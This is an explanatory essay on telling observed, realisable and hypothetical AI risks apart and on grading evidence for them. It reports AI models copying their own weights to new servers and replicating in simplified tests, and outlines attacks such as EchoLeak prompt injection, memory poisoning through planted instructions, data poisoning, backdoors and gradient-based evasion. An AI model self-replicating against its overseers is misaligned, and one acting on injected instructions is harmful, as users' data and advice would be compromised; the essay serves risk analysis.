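# Separating risks in deployed AI systems from hypothetical future risks

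## What it means for an AI risk to be observed, realisable or hypothetical

Companies, governments and researchers list ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm. Some entries describe failures that have already occurred in ordinary products, such as a chatbot making up a source. Others describe harms that would need more capable systems than anyone has built, or attackers or circumstances that do not exist yet. The lists often group both kinds under the heading "AI risks", with little to help readers tell them apart.

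Official definitions of risk are similar. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the probability that a harm will occur combined with its severity. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US standards agency, combines an event's likelihood with the size of its consequences. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) combines the same two elements in a survey that covers both harms already under way and harms still uncertain.

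The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. Suppose one fault has an even chance of costing a firm €10,000 this year, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing it €5 million. Each has an expected cost of €5,000. It is still useful to keep likelihood and severity separate, because the firm can absorb a loss of €10,000 but might not survive a loss of €5 million. None of the definitions covers whether the harm has ever happened, so anyone who wants to separate documented failures from imagined ones has to add that information.

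A risk taxonomy is a classified list of risks, with or without an estimate of how likely each one is. The taxonomy in NIST's guide has twelve categories. Its entry on confabulation, the confident production of false statements, describes a natural result of how generative models work. They produce likely continuations of text, and a likely continuation may be false. The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons opens with the words "In the future". Both entries have the same rank in the list, even though NIST had set out to leave speculative risks aside.

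A risk framework is a document or procedure that sets out which risks an organisation considers, how it rates them and what it does about them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025. These frameworks typically have an if-then form: if a model reaches a level of ability that the developer set in advance, the developer takes a stated safety measure.

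A threat model describes a single path to harm, including who or what could cause it, with what access and abilities, and by what steps. For example, a taxonomy might list "AI leaks company secrets" as a risk. In a threat model for that risk, an outsider might send an employee a message. The employee's AI assistant reads the message while looking for something else, treats a sentence in it as an instruction, and sends confidential files to an address the outsider controls. Someone can check whether each step is possible with a given product. Without such steps, there is little to classify as observed, realisable or hypothetical.

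### A case of each class

An observed risk is one where somebody has documented the harm, or the failure leading to it, in a system in real use. False legal citations are a common example. In 2023, two lawyers in New York used ChatGPT for research while trying to prevent the dismissal of an injury claim against the airline Avianca. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the Paris law lecturer Damien Charlotin, records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side challenged them, they handed in copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI fabricated, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers. The documentation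 is unusually firm because Charlotin mostly includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material.

A risk is realisable if every condition necessary for the harm holds for some system in use today, whether or not anyone has documented the harm. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Microsoft fixed it in May, according to Windows Central. The attack, called EchoLeak, let an outsider extract sensitive data from the material Copilot was working with, without the victim clicking on anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gave a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reported no evidence of malicious use. The flaw's entry in GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of software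 weaknesses, lists three judgements from the US cybersecurity agency CISA: exploitation "none", automatable "yes", technical impact "total".

EchoLeak is a realisable risk rather than an observed one. A strict reader might call it observed because Aim Labs found a way to make a commercial product fail, but a researcher's attack shows only that the conditions for an incident exist. Nobody has reported a customer who lost data or an attacker who got in.

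A hypothetical risk needs at least one condition that does not hold today. One example is an AI system that copies itself to other computers and resists every attempt to stop it. Bengio and colleagues list three requirements for severe loss of control: the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. In February 2026 they reported that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-copying, such as passing the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model had copied code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers after researchers presented them as its own.

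In October 2026, the developer Anthropic reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests that left out some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). A review from the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), weighs two studies from 2025. Pan and colleagues provide weak evidence that models can replicate on their own, while Black and colleagues provide weak evidence against this. Neither study shows a system that keeps replicating without human help while it acquires resources and evades detection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes growing evidence of the component abilities but rates current abilities as insufficient for loss of control.

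AI systems have some ability to copy themselves, at least under easy conditions, but they lack the ability to resist everyone who tries to stop them. Self-copying and self-copying that nobody can stop are different risks with different threat models. The first may well stop being hypothetical long before the second does, if the second ever does.

### Why two classes are too few

A two-way split, such as NIST's contrast between empirically demonstrated risks and more speculative ones, has no sensible place for EchoLeak. Sorting risks by whether they have happened groups EchoLeak with the unstoppable self-copying system, and a manager who puts off that whole group leaves a vulnerability open in software that staff use every day. Sorting them by whether they are possible now groups EchoLeak with false citations, which hides the fact that there are thousands of court decisions on false citations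 to learn from, while EchoLeak has no known victim.

The three classes overlap a little. If a harm has happened, the conditions for it existed at the time, so an observed risk is normally also realisable, unless somebody has since removed the cause. The practical solution is to label a risk "observed" if the harm has been documented, and "realisable" if it could happen today but hasn't yet been documented.

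A risk's class depends on facts that the analyst may not know. Between January and May 2025 the Copilot weakness existed, but few people outside Aim Labs and Microsoft can have known about it. A careful analyst elsewhere might have wrongly classed such a leak as hypothetical in March 2025. An analyst who labels a risk hypothetical is therefore claiming that some condition is absent, and should name that condition so that others can dispute it.

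### Happened, possible, likely

Arguments about AI risk often confuse whether a harm has happened, whether it could happen with today's systems, and how likely it is by a given date. Records show whether it has happened. Finding out whether it could happen now requires checking the steps of a threat model against actual products. Its likelihood by a given date is a forecast, which the other two answers do not determine.

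Nobody doubts that there will be more false citations, so the forecast is now about how often they will occur. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. EchoLeak's severity score of 9.3 does not estimate the likelihood of harm, which depended on whether an attacker would find the flaw before Microsoft closed it.

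The self-copying system shows how easily the forecast goes missing. Two outlets carried Anthropic's warning on 13 October 2026. The headline in Deccan Chronicle had it that models "may soon" self-replicate; the headline of Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026) had "will soon". The gap between "may" and "will" could be anything from a few per cent to near certainty, and "soon" is not a date. A forecast that someone could later check would need a probability, a deadline and a description of what counts: say, a 20% chance by the end of 2028 that a system keeps copies of itself running for a month on computers whose owners want it gone. (The numbers are only there to show the form.)

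A risk is hypothetical if a condition it depends on is missing today, but it may still be probable or near. If one condition is missing, the chance of harm by some date is the chance that the condition arrives by then, multiplied by the chance of harm by then if it does arrive. If engineers are already building the missing piece, the first factor might be 0.8, and with a second factor of 0.3 the result is 0.24. A flaw that exists today but that only a few specialists could find and exploit might have a 0.02 chance of causing harm over the same period. With these invented figures, the hypothetical risk is twelve times as likely as the realisable one.

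False citations were arguably still a hypothetical risk in the middle of 2022, because there was no fluent general chatbot that lawyers would use for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the fine in the Avianca case followed in June 2023. The label "hypothetical" alone does not distinguish a risk like this from one whose missing condition may take decades to arrive, or may never arrive.

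### Class and severity

An observed risk is not necessarily serious, and a hypothetical one is not necessarily catastrophic. Charlotin, who has probably read more of the false-citation cases than anyone, does not consider them a big problem and told Robert that there are fairly few of them. He attributes the decline during 2026 largely to better models and tools. Severity also varies considerably among these cases. In Charlotin's list for April and May 2026, many people who represented themselves received only a warning. In the same weeks, Georgia's Supreme Court imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it and vacated a trial court's order, and a Québec court annulled an arbitration award that relied on nonexistent authorities.

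Observed harms range from minor to grave. For this reason, the AI Act has a separate term, "serious incident", for malfunctions that lead to a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to health, property or the environment.

EchoLeak had a near-maximum severity score but caused no known harm. Hypothetical risks vary even more widely in severity. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts consider human extinction a possible outcome of loss of control, while others find such outcomes implausible. A bad haircut from a robot barber is also a hypothetical risk if no shop yet has one. A risk's class and severity cannot be inferred from each other, so a framework needs a separate column for each.

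### Which system, and when

A risk's classification should be dated, because otherwise readers can't tell when it has become outdated. Microsoft had already repaired the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot by the time the press wrote about it in June 2025. The risk from that flaw was realisable until May 2025 and has lacked a necessary condition since, so by the definition it is now hypothetical. That label sounds odd for something so recently real, but it does no harm as long as the entry includes its dates. A similar flaw in another company's assistant would be a separate entry with its own dates.

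Weapons advice is an example of movement in the opposite direction. In July 2024 NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help with biological attack planning beyond what a search engine offers. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those tests did not establish that the models give such help, but repeating the 2024 finding without its date would mislead a reader in 2026.

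Counts also need dates. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's total at 712 decisions in late December 2025. The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 in Robert's article of 23 November. It more than tripled within a year, while the quarterly numbers fell. Part of the growth seems to come from older cases that surfaced late. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390 cases for 2026. If they cover the whole database, the other 944 cases are from earlier years, well above the 712 known in late December 2025.

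The type of system matters for similar reasons, so an entry such as "AI invents legal citations" is too broad. The tool is unknown in most entries on Charlotin's list, but the identified tools include both general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and specialist legal products, such as CoCounsel and LexisNexis's Protégé. Hicks describes a connector that lets an AI assistant look up real cases in a public archive instead of guessing. An assistant with this connector should invent fewer cases, but it may still cite a real case for a point the case does not support, and checking that the case exists will not catch that error. A usable entry would therefore read something like "fabricated case citations, general chatbots and legal research assistants, court filings: observed, as of November 2026", with a separate line for real cases that an assistant has misread.

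## Scales that grade how well a risk has been shown

In the entry for fabricated citations, the word "observed" is an evidence label. An evidence label indicates whether a risk has been shown by argument, in a laboratory, in a realistic test or in real use. People who compile long lists of risks often leave these labels out, which is understandable because checking a risk in order to grade it takes far longer than copying it from a paper.

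### Lists without grades

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks and classifies them by cause and by effect. The classification by cause records whether a human or an AI system brings the harm about, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The classification by effect has seven domains, which range from discrimination to weapons. The project's public page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, divides these into 24 subdomains. False or misleading information is listed there at the same level as the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient.

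"Post-deployment" means that a harm would arise after developers have trained and released the model, whether or not anyone has observed it. The term covers false citations, but also harms from products that nobody has made yet. A pre-deployment risk, in turn, isn't necessarily hypothetical. Attackers have tampered with training data in real incidents, according to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

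The MIT database links each risk to "supporting evidence", but this consists of quotations and page numbers from the document that named the risk. It shows only that somebody wrote about the risk. To find out whether the harm has ever happened, a reader has to check what the original document is based on.

The missing label is a little surprising because the team started from a taxonomy that had one. The supplement to *The AI risk repository* (2024), an earlier version, reprints that taxonomy with its risks marked "observed" or "anticipated". The finished classification omits these marks, probably because the team would have had to grade hundreds of risks from dozens of documents with different standards of proof.

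*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reviews academic writing about threats to whole societies or economies. Its reviewers began with 1,781 documents, kept 86 and identified 13 categories of risk. They call the work purely descriptive, "without evaluating the plausibility of any of these risks or sources". They list the categories alphabetically, so the placement of loss of control first and discrimination third is not a ranking. They left out newspapers, blogs and websites because they wanted to know how academics write about systemic risk, but this excludes the news reports where many product failures first come to light. A risk's inclusion in the 13 categories therefore shows little more than that scholars discuss it.

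### Observed and anticipated

The two marks in the MIT supplement come from Weidinger and colleagues' *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) and the taxonomy they published the following year. They graded whole risks, in six areas such as misinformation and malicious use, and assigned the marks themselves. A risk was "observed" if somebody had already seen it, and "anticipated" if it would take further work to show that it occurred in the real world. They wanted the taxonomy to help developers foresee problems and deal with some of them in advance, so it made sense to list both kinds of risk together and mark the difference.

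The version the MIT team reprinted lists hate speech and false information in fields such as medicine or law as observed risks. It lists the undermining of creative economies (the livelihoods of people who make art, music or text) as an anticipated risk.

The entry on medicine and law shows that a risk's grade can depend on how broadly the risk is defined. Weidinger and colleagues could call false legal information "observed" in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, while the narrower risk that lawyers would file a chatbot's invented cases was arguably still hypothetical. Both judgements can be right, because a broad risk counts as observed as soon as any part of it has happened. People can therefore make a risk look more established by defining it broadly enough to include a documented case, or less established by narrowing the definition.

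Another weakness is that, with only two labels, "anticipated" covers both EchoLeak, the Copilot attack with no known victim, and the self-copying system that nobody can stop. The label is also fixed at publication. One documented case would be enough to change "anticipated" to "observed", but nobody is responsible for updating a printed table, and the MIT team copied the labels unchanged in 2024.

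### Feasible, demonstrated, realized

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, keeps a scale with three levels and updates it. ATLAS describes techniques, which are the single steps an attacker might take against an AI system. In September 2025 MITRE added a field called "technique maturity". The release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2025), define it as the level of evidence behind a technique's use:

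- "Feasible" means that researchers have made the technique work in a research or academic setting.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which friendly attackers test a system's defences, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- "Realized" means that a hostile party has used it in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

The middle level, "demonstrated", is the main improvement on Weidinger's two categories because EchoLeak fits in it. EchoLeak relied on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI system will read. In its July 2026 data, MITRE grades that technique "demonstrated" and grades direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instructions, "realized".

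Outsiders supply much of the evidence. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank sixteen organisations for contributing, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. Anyone can propose a technique or a case study through the website. MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so a new incident could in principle change a grade within weeks. The website now has a maturity filter, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats.

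Of the first 95 entries by number in the July 2026 data, which run from searches of technical literature to the misuse of an AI agent's tools, 45 are graded realized, 36 demonstrated and 14 feasible. Entries with higher numbers are mostly newer and include many attacks on AI agents, so their mix may well differ. The 45 realized entries are not 45 separate kinds of attack, because MITRE grades a general technique and its variants separately. A reader who checks only the general entry can therefore overrate a variant. For example, compromise of the AI supply chain is graded realized, but the variant that goes through hardware is only feasible.

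Some grades seem to conflict with MITRE's own text. MITRE gives its lowest grade, "feasible", to deepfake-assisted phishing, in which criminals use a cloned voice or face to trick people into handing over money or passwords. Yet its entry on the technique cites several real cases. In one, criminals posing as a finance chief reportedly took $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. In another, a cloned voice reportedly helped criminals persuade a bank manager in Hong Kong to transfer $35 million. The entry also cites an FBI warning about faked voices of senior US officials.

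The deepfake entry may be graded "feasible" because a realized technique needs an incident against an AI-enabled system, and these criminals targeted people. But the general entry for phishing is graded "realized", and "feasible" is a strange grade for a technique that criminals have already used to empty bank accounts. MITRE only created the deepfake entry in April 2026, so the grade may be out of date or wrong. Either way, a security team that filtered the catalogue for realized techniques would miss the deepfake entry.

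The definitions also provide no way to lower a technique's grade. Once somebody has used a technique, it stays "realized" even if every product it worked on has since been fixed. That is fine for a historical record, but a manager who needs to know what could go wrong this month has to check separately whether the technique still works on the firm's own systems.

### Harm events, near misses and issues

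A third approach is to grade what happened on a particular occasion. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed one after a year of annotating about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, call it a "harm event" if harm definitely occurred. It is a "harm issue" if harm did not occur but reasonably could have. A "near miss" is an issue in which only luck, chance or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. (The OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, has a comparable split between incidents and hazards.)

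Their example is a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps aside at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is an issue without imminent danger. The fault is the same in each case, so the grade depends on who happened to be crossing the road. An engineer assessing how dangerous the fault is should count all three, while an insurer adding up injuries needs only the first.

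The annotator must also establish a causal link. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not set the brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as AI harm, since the train's AI functions played no part. They do count the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona, where an Uber test car's model had trouble recognising people who crossed outside a marked crossing.

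Grades of this sort need a detailed account of the event, which is often missing. In CSET's first round of labels, shown in the AI Incident Database, annotators found harm in 41 cases and a near miss in 15. They marked 44 cases "unclear/unknown" because they could not tell whether anyone had suffered harm.

Harm that leaves no physical or financial trace is even harder to classify. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish football club whose automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the match. Some people would consider this an inconvenience, while others would see emotional distress and therefore harm. After reviewing many cases, the CSET team decided not to separate events from issues for intangible harms such as discrimination or misinformation. The scale therefore works best for injuries, damage and lost money, and has only one level for intangible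 harms, which make up a good part of the harms attributed to AI systems.

CSET's definition of "AI harm" includes harm issues, so a total of AI harms under this definition includes cases in which nobody was harmed. Anyone who quotes such a total should separate out the events first. CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then discontinued the work.

### Observable and speculative

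*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), by a management scholar at the University of Tunis, uses two levels for a more polemical purpose. It examines two publications from the same year which argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is likely to bring catastrophe. A table sorts risks into Level 1, "observable", and Level 2, "speculative". Level 1 contains job displacement, the amplification of bias, and the concentration of power. Level 2 contains superintelligence with goals that conflict with human ones, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors. The table also lists each risk's evidence status, such as "measured" or "hypothetical", how near it is, how tractable it is (how much people can do about it), and its current impact.

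This is the only one of these scales built to compare everyday harms directly with catastrophic ones, and it shows clearly which side of the line each risk is on. The basis for placing a risk there is less clear. El Louadi gives the evidence status of job displacement as "documented", but gives its current impact as more than 300 million jobs "at risk". Some displacement may well have occurred already, but this figure is a projection of jobs that may be lost, and projections were supposed to go in Level 2.

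A risk can also rate differently in different columns. Concentration of power, for example, is observable but has low tractability. A single level cannot express both how well a risk has been shown and how easily anyone can reduce it. The tractability ratings are also inconsistent for bias, which is medium in the table but high in the text, where it is grouped with confabulation, flattery of users and ordinary alignment difficulties.

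A more serious weakness is that the table has only two levels with nothing between them, so EchoLeak again fits neither. El Louadi counts recursive self-improvement only if it is sustained, open-ended and autonomous, and had found no case of it as of November 2025. If an AI system did half the work of designing its successor, it would fall short of that standard and the grade would stay the same, because the table has no way to record partial progress. El Louadi assigned the levels alone, based on the record of 2023 to 2025, and gives no rule for when a risk should move up.

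### One attack on every scale

Many AI assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations, such as that someone is a vegetarian. MITRE D3FEND's *Memory* describes how an attacker can exploit this by getting an instruction into the assistant's memory, either directly or through material the assistant reads, so that it affects later conversations. Suppose a user clicks on a link whose address contains a prompt instructing the assistant to remember that a certain firm is the most trustworthy supplier of office software. The assistant saves this as if the user had asked for it. A month later, the user asks which software to buy, and the assistant recommends that firm.

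People have tried this attack outside the laboratory. According to Automation Switch's *How AI agent memory gets poisoned*, Microsoft reported in February 2026 that it had found 50 distinct promotional attempts over 60 days, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The table shows the attack's grade on each scale. MITRE graded the attack itself. The creators of the other scales did not, so those grades come from applying their published definitions.

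| Scale | What it grades | Who assigns the grade | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Nothing; it records timing | Database team | Post-deployment |
| Weidinger and colleagues | A whole risk | The authors | Observed for the attempts, anticipated for losses to users |
| MITRE | One attack technique | MITRE, with outside contributors | Demonstrated in spring 2026, arguably realized |
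| Hoffmann and Frase | One occasion | Trained annotators | Event, near miss or issue, case by case |
| El Louadi | A whole risk | The author | Level 1, with no measured impact |

MITRE's grade is the most open to dispute. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS entries, listed the memory attack as "demonstrated" in May 2026. insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* gave the same grade in April to the broader technique that includes it. Another index, ai-era's *MITRE ATLAS*, describes the attack as confirmed in the wild, based on Microsoft's report. Both readings are defensible. "Realized" requires a hostile party and a real incident, and it is debatable whether a company that wants its software recommended is hostile, or whether an attempt counts as an incident if nobody knows that it worked. On balance, "realized" seems the better grade, because the companies used the technique on real people's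 assistants without their consent, which is roughly what a defender wants to know.

On CSET's scale, the 50 attempts would probably fall into different categories. If a user bought worse software on the assistant's advice and lost money, that is a harm event. If the assistant saved the instruction and the user happened to spot it just before paying, it is a near miss. If nobody clicked on the link, it is at most an issue. Microsoft's count alone is not enough to determine which of these happened, or how often. An annotator might also treat the skewed advice itself as misinformation, which would erase the distinction between events and issues.

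Level 1 on El Louadi's scale seems right because the attempts are documented and recent. But that rating puts a marketing trick with no known losses on the same level as the displacement of workers.

In the terms used for EchoLeak and false citations, memory poisoning is at least a realisable risk. It becomes an observed one once someone documents that an assistant in real use stored a planted instruction. No attacker is known to have tried EchoLeak, whereas dozens of companies tried memory poisoning. The number of companies does not show how often they succeeded. A single label does not show the difference between the two cases, so a careful entry would record attempts, successful manipulations and losses separately.

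### Why a realized technique may be rare or harmless

A technique counts as realized after one real incident. Suppose attackers try one technique on a million assistants and succeed once, and try another on a thousand assistants and succeed 200 times. Both techniques are realized, although their success rates are one in a million and one in five. The maturity field does not include the number of attempts or systems, which an analyst needs to calculate a rate. Microsoft's count of 50 attempts has the same gap, because without the number of prompts or links the company examined, readers can't tell whether such attempts are rare or common.

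Many realized techniques do no damage by themselves. MITRE grades buying consumer hardware and opening accounts with online services as realized because attackers have done both in preparation for something else. Direct prompt injection is also realized, but its consequences depend on what the AI system can reach. If someone tricks a shop's chatbot into writing a rude poem, the technique has worked, but the shop has lost very little. The same trick could be expensive if used on an assistant that can read the company's mail and send files.

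Evidence that each step of an attack has been realized does not show that the whole attack has, so the grade for the attack has to come from evidence about the full sequence. A threat model might require an attacker to open an account, plant an instruction, get the assistant to use a tool and then move the stolen data out unnoticed. Attackers may have managed each step against different products without anyone completing all four in a row against the same one.

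A less damaging technique can get a higher maturity grade than a more damaging one. For example, an attacker's purchase of an ordinary computer ranks above the faked video call that reportedly cost Arup $25 million. A security team can use MITRE's filter to find techniques that attackers have already tried, but it needs its own estimates of frequency and loss to decide which to deal with first.

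## Checking a risk's assumptions against real systems

MITRE's grades record that an attack has worked somewhere. A company that wants to know whether it could work on the company's own systems has to look at what the attack needs. Each need is an enabling assumption, a condition that must be true for a threat model to produce its harm. An analyst can check these one at a time:

1. Write the threat model as a chain of enabling assumptions, with one entry for each thing the attacker or the AI system must have, know or do.
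2. Ask of each assumption whether it holds in a system that people use now, and name the system.
3. Cite the evidence and its date. If there is no good evidence either way, write "not known".
4. For each assumption that fails, say what would make it true, such as a leak, a new product or a cheaper tool.
5. Class the risk by its weakest link. A single failed assumption makes it hypothetical, however solid the others are. If every assumption holds for the same system, the risk is realisable, or observed if there is a documented case.

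If no assumption fails but one is "not known", the class stays open until somebody checks that link.

Many harms have more than one route, and each route needs its own chain of assumptions. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) uses a tree to show the routes for attacking software that watches a network's traffic for signs of a break-in. The tree uses "and" to join conditions that an attacker must meet together, "or" to join alternatives, and a question mark to flag each condition of doubtful feasibility.

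An attacker could change the numbers that the detector's model receives, or change the network packets from which the detector calculates those numbers. Changing the numbers directly requires access to the inside of the detector, which an outsider normally lacks. Packets are easier to reach, but the changed packets must still travel correctly, do their damage, and produce the numbers the attacker intended. Each route is only as feasible as its hardest requirement, but the attacker needs only one route, so the harm is as feasible as the easiest one.

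### What attackers need and what companies allow

Much of the evidence about access in attacks on machine-learning models comes from a survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They worked out what six much-studied attacks require and asked people who build AI systems whether an outsider would have it. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions and ran from April to July 2023. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question, and about half had models in production.

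| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed | Respondents who gave outsiders that access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alters training data so that the model performs worse | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Plants a trigger that later causes a chosen error | Training data and model inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, model known | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | Model and inputs | 4.1% |
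| Evasion, model unknown | The same, without seeing inside the model | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by studying its answers | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Infers traits of the training data from the model's internals | Model weights | 4.8% |

Every figure in the last column is above zero, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six threat models apply in practice. They also conclude that researchers often overestimate what attackers can do, especially in the quantities they assume. Of 16 poisoning papers in a survey that Grosse and colleagues drew on, 13 tested attacks that altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three tested attacks that altered more. Yet 30.3% of respondents took no training data from public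 sources, where an outsider might tamper with it, and another 20.4% took less than a tenth of their training data from such sources.

Papers and real systems also differ in how many queries, or inputs, they let an attacker submit. Eight of 11 papers on evasion without knowledge of the model needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. More than a third allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit.

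This comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. The share of vulnerable systems is therefore larger than the share with a matching limit. Grosse and colleagues make the same point about poisoning, where an attack that alters 5% of the data could affect 40.6% of their respondents if nobody filters the public data first.

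The backdoor figure shows why an analyst should look for one system in which every assumption holds rather than multiply separate percentages. Outsiders could reach the training data of 6.6% of respondents and query the models of about 40%. If the two kinds of access were independent, about 3% of systems would allow both. In fact, 4.7% did, so systems that allowed one kind of access were more likely to allow the other.

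The survey is a limited guide to 2026. Its sample leans towards Europe and North America, and its margin of error is around six percentage points. Respondents could report only the access they knew about, so real exposure may be higher. The team also left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about AI assistants and agents. Above all, the survey does not establish that an attacker who gains access would succeed, stay unnoticed or gain enough to justify the effort.

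### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A gradient shows, for each number in a model's input, in which direction and how strongly a small change would increase the model's error. White-box access means that the attacker knows the model's internals, including the parameters needed to calculate the gradient. The simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, uses one formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

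Here x is the original input, J is the model's error, ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that error with respect to x, and ε is the size of the change. Suppose one feature of a malicious file has the value 0.40 and ε is 0.05. If the detector's error rises as that feature increases, the attacker changes the value to 0.45. If the error falls, the attacker changes it to 0.35. The attacker does this to every feature at once, and together these small changes can make the detector misclassify the file.

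Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that criminals use much simpler tactics than gradient-based attacks, and that companies have therefore given little priority to defending against gradient-based ones. The team, which included researchers at Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the company's detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks that criminals have used for decades, such as blurred or cropped logos and misspelt names.

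The same work explains why computing gradients might not be worth an attacker's effort. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, some of which use no machine learning, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The number of queries is also an incomplete measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team used only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on knowledge of phishing. Counting only queries would leave out the days of skilled work, and of the 88 papers on attacks and defences reviewed in the same work, only three gave any cost in money.

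Apruzzese and colleagues don't rule out gradient attacks: "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!" They examined phishing pages about which the detector was unsure, so their sample could have missed any gradient attack that worked well enough to make the detector confident a page was harmless. The phishing data are therefore good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradient attacks.

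### Attacks described as real

Even papers that describe their attacks as realistic often leave out a necessary step. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines one such paper, *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*, from a 2023 security conference. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who plans to open a patient's file without triggering the hospital's monitoring software, by making innocent-looking requests that hide the illicit one.

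It assumes that the attacker knows the monitoring model's internal workings, although a hospital would normally leave such software to its IT staff. It also assumes detailed knowledge of other people's requests. Even the version with partial knowledge requires about 30% of a week's log, or nearly 25,000 requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140 requests from that week. Someone in IT could help the attacker, but could also bypass the monitoring altogether.

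*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, describes six common problems in reports of "real-world" adversarial attacks. The first is that an attack may work mathematically, but the conditions it requires would usually make an easier crime possible too. For example, an attacker who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. Other problems include goals that the attack would not achieve, experiments that leave out the rest of the system, and attacks by academics that nobody with bad intentions has an obvious reason to copy. The paper also reviews a printed hat sticker that stops face recognition from working, though a person wearing it may well attract more attention from the guards.

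Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as "unrealistic" or "impractical" and put its likelihood at about zero. They are judging the risk to an average company, partly from experience. Their ratings can help such a company set its budget, but they don't settle whether the risk is present in deployed systems or hypothetical. That depends on whether any system in use meets the conditions the attack requires. Grosse and colleagues found respondents whose training data outsiders could reach, and MITRE records real cases of tampering.

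White-box access is another condition that is rare overall but present in particular settings. Raff and colleagues identify two. In the first, somebody has already stolen a company's model or data. The face-recognition company Clearview AI, for example, left source code and credentials exposed through a badly configured server. In the second, a product runs on the customer's own machine, where an attacker can take it apart, as with antivirus software for home users. The assumption that attackers lack access to the model would be wrong in both settings.

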